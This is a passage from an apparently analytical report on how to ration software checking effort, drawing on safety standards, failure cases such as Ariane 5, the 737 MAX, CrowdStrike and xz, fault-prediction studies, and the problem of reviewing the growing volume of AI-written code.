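*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) found no technical basis for assuming that the software techniques in IEC 61508 achieve the failure rates the standard sets for each safety integrity level. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly likewise see a "large inductive gap" in standards that rely on the quality of the development process to show that software is safe enough.

Bishop proposed setting targets for the number of dangerous faults instead. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of φ per hour, and developers repair it as soon as it first causes one. It survives T hours of testing with probability e^(−φT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is φ · e^(−φT). That expression is largest when φ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). If N faults are present at the start of testing, the failure rate afterwards is therefore at most

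λ = N / (eT)

provided that the pattern of use stays the same. With 10,000 hours of testing, meeting the SIL 1 limit of 10^-5 dangerous failures an hour requires N to be no more than 0.27. Bishop interprets this as a chance of at least 73% that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Each higher level requires ten times fewer, so the figure for SIL 4 is about 0.0003.

He then applied the formula to a real 200,000-line program whose developers had followed a SIL 1 process. They had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and he estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of testing, the formula's worst-case estimate was one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, while SIL 1 allows no more than one every 100,000 hours. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. This suggests that the formula was cautious, but the run was far too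 short to confirm that the system met the SIL 1 target. The system was still acceptable because other protections would limit the harm.

The same process applied to a 10,000-line program might leave only 0.05 dangerous faults, which would meet the SIL 1 target. Researchers could therefore mistake the effect of small size for the effect of strict checking. If designers keep their most critical components small, as supporters of redesign recommend, those components will fail less often even if the extra checks achieve nothing.

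### Better organisations and cheaper strictness

Oddur Benediktsson's work suggests that meeting strict levels may take less effort than engineers expect. He estimated, as mentioned earlier, that SIL 3 software takes only about 1.7 times the effort of an ordinary product. According to *The Cost of Quality* (Ganssle, 2012), he also calculated that an organisation with well-managed development processes could offset the whole increase.

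The estimate comes from COCOMO II, a cost model fitted to data from past projects. Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick (2001), in *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems*, give its main formula as

effort = a · R · (size)^(b + 0.01P)

where R rises from 0.82 for software whose failure would be a slight inconvenience to 1.26 for software that could endanger life. P falls from 7.8 for the least mature organisations to zero for the most mature. For a program of 100,000 lines, the least mature need 1.43 times the effort of the most mature. The most mature organisation could therefore write life-critical software with only about 7% more effort than the least mature would need for software that hardly matters.

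But this compares two different organisations. Within any one organisation, the life-critical program still takes 1.54 times the effort. A team that improves its processes saves on lenient projects as well as strict ones, so the saving is not a reason to choose a stricter level. The model estimates effort rather than the number of remaining faults, and its values of R do not correspond to safety integrity levels.

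Benediktsson and colleagues also report that, in trials of a method for assessing software processes, 36% of the engineering processes on highly safety-critical projects reached capability level 3 or above, compared with 19% on other projects. Capability here means how well an organisation defines, manages and measures a process. Only 31 of the assessed engineering processes were from highly critical projects, and organisations volunteered for the trials, so the pattern may not be general. If it is, strict levels would be associated with fewer faults partly because better-run teams do the work. Some of those teams may be better run because a standard required it, which makes the effect of strict levels hard to separate from the effect of better-run teams.

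### What extra coverage can find

The effect of MC/DC is easy to confuse with the effect of running more tests. The reverse-thrust expression in the earlier example, A and (B or C), has eight possible combinations of inputs, and there are 255 incorrect ways to assign true or false to them. Two tests that achieve decision coverage rule out 192 of the 255, or 75%. Four tests that achieve MC/DC rule out 240, or 94%, but so would any other four distinct tests.

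MC/DC does better on the mistakes that programmers are likely to make. Seven plausible slips are:

- A or B or C
- A and B and C
- A and B
- A and C
- A alone
- B or C
- (A and B) or C

The four MC/DC tests from the earlier example catch the first six of the seven slips. Another set of four tests could make all three conditions true, all three false, only A false, and only C true. These tests achieve decision coverage but catch only three slips. A fair experiment on coverage must therefore compare equal numbers of tests and use realistic faults.

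Any benefit is also limited to expressions with at least two conditions, which made up only about a fifth of the expressions in the level A systems that Hayhurst and colleagues described.

### The service record of airborne software

Defenders of DO-178C rely on aviation's good record. That record is evidence that the whole system of design, checking and operation works, but it is much weaker evidence about whether level A software is more reliable than level B software.

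Backups and pilots prevent many software failures from becoming accidents. Software that fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours causes one accident in 10 million hours if protections catch 99.9% of those failures. Software that fails dangerously once in a million hours has the same accident rate if its protections catch only 90%.

Repairs in service also make the accident record harder to interpret. Bishop argues that engineers can claim higher levels of safety when they account for outside protections and repairs made after failures. Suppose an aircraft type enters service with ten dangerous software faults, engineers remove each fault from the whole fleet after the first failure it causes, and one failure in 100 leads to an accident. The expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is then at most 0.1, so the fleet would most likely have no accidents despite the ten faults it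 started with.

Reporting also differs between levels. Investigators examine a crash in detail, but a crew may restart a faulty maintenance log without reporting it. The levels reflect the worst possible consequence of a failure, so counting accidents would make level D software look safer than level A software even if the level D software failed far more often.

Finally, the worst failures are too rare for us to compare their rates under stricter and looser checking. Even 10 million flight hours without a catastrophic software failure would be only about 1/300 of the hours needed to confirm that aviation's target had been met.

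### A study that would settle the question

A convincing study would give several teams the same specifications and randomly assign the criticality level each team must follow for each component. Every team would work at more than one level, so that differences in skill between teams could not explain the result. Assessors who did not know the levels would agree in advance what counts as a dangerous fault, then examine all the finished components with the same methods. They would also run each component without its backups for long periods under simulated use and record its failures and working hours.

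The assessors would not find every fault, so they would need an estimate of how many they had missed. Sundell, Torkar and colleagues note that following a standard does not show how many faults remain, and they offer a statistical method for estimating that number from test results.

The study would have to be large. Suppose level B leaves one significant fault per thousand lines and level A leaves half as many. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, the study would need about 46,000 lines at each level, even if fault counts varied only by chance. At the middle of the Eurocontrol ranges, writing and checking that code would take about 43 person-years. If level B left only 0.07 faults per thousand lines, the density in Stroud's case, the study would need about 650,000 lines at each level and more than 600 person-years.

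A study requiring less work could take finished level B components, apply only the extra checks for level A, and record what each check finds and how long it takes. This would take about 13 person-years for 46,000 lines, based on the same Eurocontrol figures. It would miss any improvement from developers writing code more carefully when they know stricter checks will follow. But it would measure how many dangerous faults each additional hour of checking removes, which is the most useful number for deciding how to allocate effort.

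## Can the important components be identified in advance?

Every rule for checking some components more than others depends on a forecast. Severity grading requires forecasting the impact of a failure, and the expected-loss rule also requires forecasting its likelihood. Even redesign depends on correctly choosing which components belong in the trusted core. Engineers have badly misjudged impact in several well-documented disasters, usually when someone already had the information needed to correct the rating. Forecasts of likelihood do much better than chance within an established project, but they still miss many important faults.

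### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). The fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and motion. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the system before lift-off and did nothing useful afterwards, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This had allowed a quick restart after an interrupted countdown on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need it.

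Engineers had examined this code and found seven variables that might cause an error during conversion to another number format, according to the report of the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board. Protecting a variable used computing time, and the project wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. The engineers therefore protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

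One of the three, a value related to horizontal velocity, met that condition only on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The program stored the value as a 16-bit number, which can be no larger than 32,767. For example, a value proportional to velocity that peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5, which is over the limit.

The engineers also misjudged what an error would do. The specification required the computer to shut down after any such error, because the designers were thinking of random hardware faults, which a backup unit could cover. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier, so an error in an unnecessary calculation destroyed the rocket.

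The inertial reference unit had passed rigorous environmental tests, but nobody had tested it on the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of its specification. They had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but dropped this plan in 1992, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The inquiry board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the failure. The planned trajectory was enough information to correct the unit's rating without estimating a probability.

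### The Boeing 737 MAX

A rating can also become outdated during a single project. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says the original version worked only at higher speeds, in conditions unusual for an airliner, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

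The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the hazard assessments had not been consistently revised as MCAS changed. The safety analysis rated an MCAS failure condition "hazardous", which requires a probability of no more than 10^-7. To meet that limit, the analysis multiplied the probability of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, because the aircraft would rarely be in the relevant flight conditions. This allowed the system itself to fail with a probability of up to 10^-4. The reviewers said that this was not a standard industry approach. A "catastrophic" rating would have lowered the overall limit to 10^-9.

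The milder rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Insurance Journal (2020), citing an investigation by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, reports that Boeing assumed pilots would recognise the problem within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and reach the full 2.5 degrees within ten. If the original version moved at the same rate, it would have stopped after about 2.2 seconds. The redesign therefore made the aircraft's safety depend much more on the pilots' speed. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, as it did more than 20 times on Lion Air Flight 610.

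Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents but never told the FAA. In December 2015, a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA asked whether a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, could make MCAS activate wrongly. This happened in both crashes, which killed 346 people. The version of MCAS on Boeing's military tanker used at least two such sensors.

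An estimate of likelihood also helped obscure the danger. The Columbian reports that Boeing had analyzed a failure of the sensor and judged it potentially catastrophic, but accepted the risk because it considered the failure extremely remote. Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document, so the FAA never saw it.

It is less clear how much the regulator knew about the redesign. Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the wider speed range. AIN (2020) reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the changes but that key certification engineers said they did not. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process, which relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant.

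Boeing had a reason to understate the change, an example of the pressure on severity grading described earlier. In 2013 its employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older function, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact".

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed an update that crashed Windows computers around the world, 8.5 million of them according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). The update was available for only 78 minutes.

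CrowdStrike's product runs partly in the Windows kernel, where a serious error stops the whole machine. The company released two kinds of update for it, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows how differently it checked them:

| | Program code | Detection content |
|---|---|---|
| What CrowdStrike considered it | Software | Configuration data |
| Checks before release | Automated and manual tests, including stress tests | An automated validator, after a stress test of the general template |
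| Release | In stages, starting with CrowdStrike's own machines | To all online customers at once |
| Customer's choice | Newest version or one of the two before it | None |

The content was data, not code, but a program in the kernel read it, so bad content could do as much damage as bad code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the failure. The template for this kind of content had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. In every test and every earlier release, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One new piece of content had a real condition in that field, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed. The validator had passed the content because it was also written for 21 values.

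CrowdStrike had trusted the update partly because four earlier pieces of content of the same type had worked. Under the pessimistic formula given earlier, 1/(n + 2), four successes alone leave a one-in-six chance that the next release will fail. The company had other evidence that justified a lower figure, but none of it covered the 21st field. CrowdStrike already knew the three facts it needed to rate the content's importance correctly: which program read it, with what privileges, and on how many machines at once.

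### xz Utils and Heartbleed

The xz Utils back door is harder to blame on a bad rating. To most people xz was a compression library, maintained largely by volunteers. But some Linux distributions had modified their remote-login server, OpenSSH, and their changes made it load the library indirectly. Anyone who controlled xz could therefore attack the program that decides who may log in. A map of which programs load which libraries would have revealed this dependency, and distributions had the information to draw one. OpenSSH's developers could easily have missed it, because the distributions had introduced it.

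A higher rating might not have been enough. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the malicious code was in compressed files disguised as test data. The files that activated it were in the release packages but not in the public repository, so a reviewer who read the repository would have seen nothing obviously wrong. Comparing the packages with the repository would have been more useful than rereading the source code.

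The discovery of the xz backdoor owed a lot to luck. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes investigating remote logins that used too much processing time, along with errors from a memory-checking tool. The affected versions had been out for only about a month. Delalande (2024), in *Re*, a reply posted the same day, hoped that recent Linux kernel changes involving the same contributor would get extra scrutiny. This was sensible, since evidence against one contributor raises the likelihood of problems in everything else that person has worked on.

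Heartbleed was a fault in a component that people knew was important but still did not check enough, the encryption library OpenSSL. Researchers disclosed the fault in April 2014. It let an attacker read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, because the code did not check a length stated in a request. Much of the web plainly depended on OpenSSL, yet the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. The companies that relied on it could have paid for more checking, but each could also leave the cost to the others, as in Varian's model of shared effort.

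### What accidents cannot show

These cases do not show how often ratings are wrong, because components that engineers rated correctly and then made safe do not lead to accident reports. The Ariane board noted that reviews on a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of problems and potential failures.

Even good ratings can leave most of the disasters in low-rated components. Suppose a company has 1,000 components, 40 of which could cause a disaster. It rates 50 components high, including 36 of the dangerous ones, and checks them so thoroughly that each dangerous one has only a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The other four get little checking and have a 25% chance each. On average, the four low-rated components cause 1 disaster and the 36 high-rated ones cause 0.72.

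| | Dangerous components | Chance of disaster for each | Expected disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 36 | 2% | 0.72 |
| Rated low | 4 | 25% | 1.00 |

About 58% of the expected disasters come from low-rated components, although the company correctly identified 90% of the dangerous ones. Someone who read only the accident reports could conclude that the ratings were almost worthless.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. A question about a single sensor stands out now, but it was one of many that engineers asked during a long project. To judge whether such warnings are useful, researchers would need to know how often similar warnings were false alarms.

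### Where faults are likely to be

The statistical evidence on likelihood is better, because developers record thousands of faults for every disaster. In *Predicting the Location and Number of Faults in Large Software Systems*, Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell (2005) studied two industrial systems, with 17 and nine releases, and predicted how many faults each file would contain in each release. The 20% of files with the highest predictions contained 71–92% of the faults that testers and users later detected, with an average of 83%.

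A predictor of this kind takes four steps to build:

1. Record the features of each file in past releases, such as its length, its age, whether developers changed it, and how many faults it had before.
2. Record how many faults people found in each file after those measurements.
3. Fit a formula that relates the features to the number of faults.
4. Apply the formula to the files in the next release and rank them.

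Ostrand and colleagues used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely, in which each feature of a file multiplies its expected number of faults. In a simplified example, a file has 0.5 expected faults per thousand lines. That rate triples if developers have just changed the file and doubles if it had faults in the last release. A 2,000-line file that meets both conditions would then have 6 expected faults, while a 200-line file that meets neither would have 0.1.

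The concentration of faults partly reflects the size of the files. Suppose the top 20% of files contain 83% of the faults but also 60% of the code. They have about 20 times as many faults per file as the rest, but only 3.3 times as many per line. Faults per line matter more to a reviewer whose work depends on the number of lines. When Ostrand and colleagues ranked the files of one system by predicted faults per line, the top 20% contained 62% of the faults, but in a much smaller share of the code. The files selected by a highly simplified version of their original predictor still contained 73–74% of the faults, so a team may get much of the benefit without a complicated model.

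A component's past faults do not always predict its future ones. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) studied telephone-switching software from Ericsson in *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System*. About 20% of the modules contained about 60% of the faults that testers found before release. But the modules with the most faults before release tended to have few afterwards, possibly because testers had examined them more thoroughly and left fewer faults for customers to find.

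Uneven testing can distort the data used to train a fault predictor. Suppose two files have ten faults each, and testers find eight in the first and two in the second. Using a predictor trained on those counts would direct more testing to the first file, although only two faults remain there and eight remain in the second. Fault-prediction studies also usually count faults without weighting them by harm.

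### New projects

Defect predictors work much less well on projects they weren't trained on. In *Cross-project Defect Prediction*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) trained predictors on one project and applied them to another, testing 622 combinations from 12 applications. Only 21 combinations (3.4%) scored above 75% on all three measures of accuracy, their standard for success.

The same measurement can mean different things in different projects. Fifty changes a month may be a sign of trouble in a small, stable library but normal in a busy web application. Projects also differ in what they record as a fault and in how carefully they link each repair to the code that caused the problem. A new project has no history to use in correcting for these differences, so its managers have the weakest forecasts when they first decide where to check.

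### When developers see the forecast

A forecast is useful only if it changes what people do. In *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (2013), Lewis, Lin and colleagues tested whether bug forecasts changed how developers at Google reviewed code. They added warnings about fault-prone files to the code review tool and found no identifiable change in how long reviews took or how many comments reviewers made.

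The method ranked files by their history of repairs. In the version that Google described in 2011, each repair added

1 / (1 + e^(−12t + 12))

to a file's score, where t runs from 0 for the earliest repair to 1 for the present. A repair made today adds 0.5 and one from halfway through the history adds 0.0025, about 200 times less. This favours files with recent problems, but a developer who repairs a fault also raises the file's score. The warning did not tell reviewers what might be wrong or what they could do to remove it, which may explain why they carried on as before.

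Meta attached its forecasts to an action. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe models that score each code change by its risk of causing a serious incident for users. The company can hold back the riskiest changes, for example at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to respond. The researchers tested the models on past changes:

| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by choosing at random | Caught by a conventional statistical model | Caught by the best language models |
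|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The language models did better only after training on risk data, and a smaller language model did worse than the conventional model. Meta said in 2025 that the scores had helped it end major code freezes, periods when developers are not allowed to release changes. Meta's own account does not separate the effect of the scores from that of other precautions.

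Even a risk score nearly four times better than chance can miss most serious incidents. If 1 change in 1,000 causes a serious incident, 100,000 changes cause 100. Using the conventional model to hold back the riskiest 5% of changes would catch about 19 of these incidents and delay about 267 changes for each one caught. The other 81 would come from changes with lower risk scores. Such scores are therefore useful for deciding where to add extra checks, but they don't justify exempting everything else from checking.

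Using the scores also makes them harder to evaluate. If Meta holds back a risky change and an engineer repairs it, no incident occurs, and the change may look safe in the records. Meta could correct for this by recording what reviewers find in the changes it holds back.

### Reducing the damage from a wrong rating

As the earlier three-component example showed, small errors in an estimate barely change the best plan, but a tenfold error changes it a great deal. So the most useful precautions are the ones that catch large errors.

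One is to rate a component again whenever something changes that its rating depended on. The Ariane board recommended identifying every implicit assumption that the code made about the values it would receive, and checking those assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use. The Joint Authorities Technical Review likewise recommended that the FAA consider adding ways for design changes to feed back into safety assessments. If a rating records the facts it relies on, a team can decide in advance what will reopen it:

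- The component gains more authority, as when MCAS's limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.
- It moves to a new environment, as the alignment software did.
- A more critical component starts to depend on it, as OpenSSH came to depend on xz.
- Different people gain control of its releases.

Who does the rating also matters. The Ariane board wanted reviewers from outside the project to take part and to examine the substance of the arguments rather than confirm that someone had done the checks. A rater can also set likelihood aside and ask what would happen if the component did the worst thing its permissions allowed. The answer is close to the risk achievement worth that nuclear engineers calculate. Asking this about CrowdStrike's content would have exposed the danger, however reliable the earlier releases had been.

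Another precaution is to give every component a minimum check, which works even when the component's rating is wrong. After the outage, CrowdStrike began to test every new piece of content, not just the first of each type, and to release content in stages. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected machines, and monitoring had stopped the release there, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

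The value of a minimum check on every component depends on what else the team could do with the time. In the example of 1,000 components, suppose that checking each of the 950 low-rated ones for an hour would halve the risk from the four dangerous ones among them, preventing 0.5 expected disasters. Spending the same 950 hours on the 50 high-rated components would prevent more only if it removed at least 70% of their remaining risk, which is unlikely after so much earlier checking. If the minimum check took ten hours per component, the time could easily be better spent on the high-rated ones.

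Random audits of low-rated components measure how often the ratings are wrong, which accident reports cannot do. The audits also make it riskier for an attacker to rely on a low rating, as in the inspection game. But a small audit can miss rare errors. If the company picks 60 of its 950 low-rated components at random, it has only about a 23% chance of including any of the four dangerous ones. If the auditors find no dangerous components, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5% of the low-rated components are dangerous, so more than 40 could still be dangerous.

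The company can get more from the same effort by auditing ratings before it audits code. An auditor might need half an hour to establish which programs load a component, what privileges it has and what has changed since its last rating. At that rate, reviewing all 950 ratings would take 475 hours, less than the 600 needed to examine 60 components for ten hours each. This review could have found the problems with xz and CrowdStrike's content, but probably not the one on Ariane 5, because finding it required comparing the software's limits with the new trajectory. The company could then audit the code of the components whose ratings looked doubtful, along with a random sample of the rest to learn what the quick review misses.

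## Rationing human review of code written by AI

AI tools can increase the number of code changes much faster than a company can hire people to review them. In the expected-loss model, spreading the same review hours over more changes raises the threshold m, so more changes fall below it and get no human review. Catalini and colleagues used an economic model to predict queues of AI-written code, and there is now evidence of them.

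In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers, which found that autonomous coding agents raised commits (saved changes) by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Bhati attributes the difference to review, testing and other stages that did not speed up as much as writing code.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

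The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests a month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI probably did not cause all of that increase. When the researchers compared developers before and after they started using the tools, their main estimate of the effect was a 1.46-fold increase. Even that figure is uncertain because the developers chose when to start.

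Review changed more than output per developer did:

| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many requests, and the median request grew from 35 lines to 61. The median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, so most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The records do not show how often a reviewer read a change carefully and had nothing to add.

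The slowest tenth of requests that did get a human comment took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through this kind of review. The study does not report whether the changes that skipped it were less important.

Open-source projects show a less consistent pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and that the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use. The gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific AI users may explain it.

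### What merge and revert rates miss

The share of requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues treat these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the figures do not show that quality stayed the same. The merge rate can stay high if reviewers become more lenient. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of fixing it.

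Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month, 2% are faulty, and developers notice and revert half of the faulty ones. The revert rate is 1%, and 100 faulty changes remain. A year later the company merges 20,000 changes a month, 4% are faulty, and busier developers revert only a quarter of the faulty ones. The revert rate is still 1%, but 600 faulty changes now remain.

Counts of bug repairs are also hard to interpret. By April 2026, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug-fix requests per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many requests of all kinds. The extra repairs could have fixed old bugs or new ones in AI-written code, and the researchers had no issue-tracker data to tell which. Developers were not disproportionately likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code. This is mildly reassuring, but the data could not link a repair to the lines it repaired.

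### What to do with a growing queue

Suppose a team can review 100 changes a day and 90 arrive. In the simplest queueing model, in which arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average time from submission to the end of review is

1 / (100 − 90) = 0.1 working days

or 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. With 99 arrivals a day, it is a full day. With 200, the backlog grows by 100 changes every day. After 20 working days, 2,000 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait another 20 days.

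The team could still review everything in order of arrival, but the delay before each review would keep growing. If the team holds back each change until someone has reviewed it, only half of the new work ships. If it releases changes first and reviews them later, a fault that arrives on day 20 has 20 days to cause harm before anyone looks for it.

To compare the alternatives, suppose that 5% of the 200 daily changes are faulty. Twenty changes affect components where a fault would cause a loss of 50, and the other 180 affect components where the loss would be 2. An ordinary review catches 60% of faults. The team can also run an automatic check on every change, and this check catches half of the faults.

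| How the team spends 100 reviews a day | Expected daily loss | With the automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 68.0 | 34.0 |
| Review a random half of the changes | 47.6 | 23.8 |
| Review every change for half the usual time | 43.0 | 21.5 |
| Review all 20 high-impact changes and a random 80 of the rest | 33.2 | 16.6 |
| Review the 20 high-impact changes twice and a random 60 of the rest | 22.4 | 11.2 |

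Reviewing everything quickly does better than random sampling here because the exponential model assumes that the first half of a review finds more faults than the second. Under this assumption, a half-length review catches 37% of faults. If hurried reviewers caught less than 30%, random sampling would be better. Many approvals at the company in the study had no comments, which is a reason to worry that hurried reviewers would catch that few.

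Sending reviewers to the high-impact changes does much better than either, even if some ratings are wrong. Without the automatic check, if the team mistakes four of the 20 high-impact changes for ordinary ones, the loss under the fourth plan rises from 33.2 to 36.3. The increase is small partly because the team picks its remaining reviews at random, so some of the misrated changes still get reviewed. The team could also use change-risk scores like Meta's to decide which ordinary changes to review.

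Bhati likewise recommends matching the depth of review to the risk of each change, as risk-based testing does for components.

The last column of the table assumes that the automatic check and the human reviewers miss faults independently. If the check caught only faults that a reviewer would also catch, the fourth plan would leave a loss of 28.2 instead of 16.6, because the check would help only with the 100 changes that nobody reviewed.

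### Checking selected steps inside a coding agent

A coding agent also has to decide where to spend its checking effort. It solves a task in dozens of steps, such as reading a file, editing code or running a test, and a bad step can waste many later ones. One remedy is to generate several possible actions at each step and have a model choose the best. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, compared this with checking only selected steps, using two AI models on 500 software repair tasks:

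| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Every step, checked by the same model | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Every step, checked by a small model | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, checked by a small trained model | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

Having MiniMax check every step of its own work cost 3.0 to 3.9 times the baseline, depending on token prices, and solved no more tasks. In the selective method, a small model first scores the action that the agent proposes. The agent goes ahead if the score is high; otherwise, it generates alternatives and the small model picks one. The agent had to generate alternatives on fewer than 4% of steps, or one to two steps per task. The cost figures treat the small model as free to run, so the true cost would be somewhat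 higher.

Checking can pay for itself if better choices make the agent finish sooner. Let c be the share of steps that it checks, and z the fraction by which checking shortens the work. With three candidate actions per check and one illustrative set of prices, the cost formula of Zou and colleagues reduces to this break-even condition, which leaves out the cost of selecting the steps:

(1 − z) · (1 + 1.92c) = 1

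To break even, checking would have to shorten the work by 66% if every step is checked, or by 9% if 5% of steps are checked. The largest reductions in the experiment were 17% and 19%, when the models checked every step.

The selective method barely changed the number of steps, so its benefit came from solving more tasks. On 100 tasks, MiniMax would solve about 1.7 more with it, at the added cost of nine unchecked attempts. The method is therefore worthwhile if an extra solved task is worth more than the cost of roughly five attempts.

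The choice of which steps to check seems to matter more than the number checked. In a preliminary experiment, MiniMax solved 75.0% of tasks at 1.39 times the baseline cost when every fifth step was checked. It solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the baseline cost when only the closing steps, about 4% of the total, were checked. Each figure comes from a single run, and the 1.6-point difference is only eight tasks. The benchmark's tests are also imperfect. Bhati cites an OpenAI audit that found material problems in 59.4% of 138 of the benchmark's harder tasks.

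### A million lines checked mainly by existing tests

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator used AI agents to translate about 535,000 lines of it from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of tokens at standard prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, the AI model that wrote the code.

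The port added just over a million lines. At 200 lines an hour, the rate assumed earlier for the Camry software, one person would need about 126 working weeks to read them once. Sumner read many of them but relied mainly on two other checks:

- Two AI reviewers examined each piece of code. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to find ways in which it was wrong. Among the faults they caught was one that would have released the same block of memory twice.
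- Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript, which could run unchanged on the old and new versions. On Linux it had more than 60,000 tests containing about 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port after every test passed on six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

By early July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, cases where the new version got something wrong that the old one got right. One instruction was inside a debugging check that Rust leaves out of released programs, so a feature worked in development but broke for users. A placeholder value reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Certain text with an odd number of bytes crashed the program.

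Nineteen faults is few for a million lines, but the count includes only those noticed in the first eight weeks. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, which shows that the team's earlier tests could miss many bugs. Passing the suite also could not show that the two versions behave alike on other inputs, that the code is secure, or that people can maintain it. The team later ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing Bun's parsers continuously, which led to about 15 more proposed changes.

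Anthropic also put the port into its coding tool, Claude Code, in June, and Willison (2026) found signs of the unreleased version in his own copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch, but users may not notice or report rare faults.

This method suits ports unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do, and the tests existed before the AI wrote any code. A team building a new feature has no old version to compare it with, and may ask the same model to write both the code and the tests.

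### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistakes

Suppose a specification says that customers must be at least 18. A model misreads this as "over 18", writes code that rejects an 18-year-old, and then writes a test that checks for the rejection. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much seeing faulty code weakens the tests a model writes. They had five AI models write solutions to short programming problems and kept only faulty ones, favouring faults that few of the existing tests exposed. The models' tests caught 25% of the faults when written before the code, but about 14% when written after the faulty code. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

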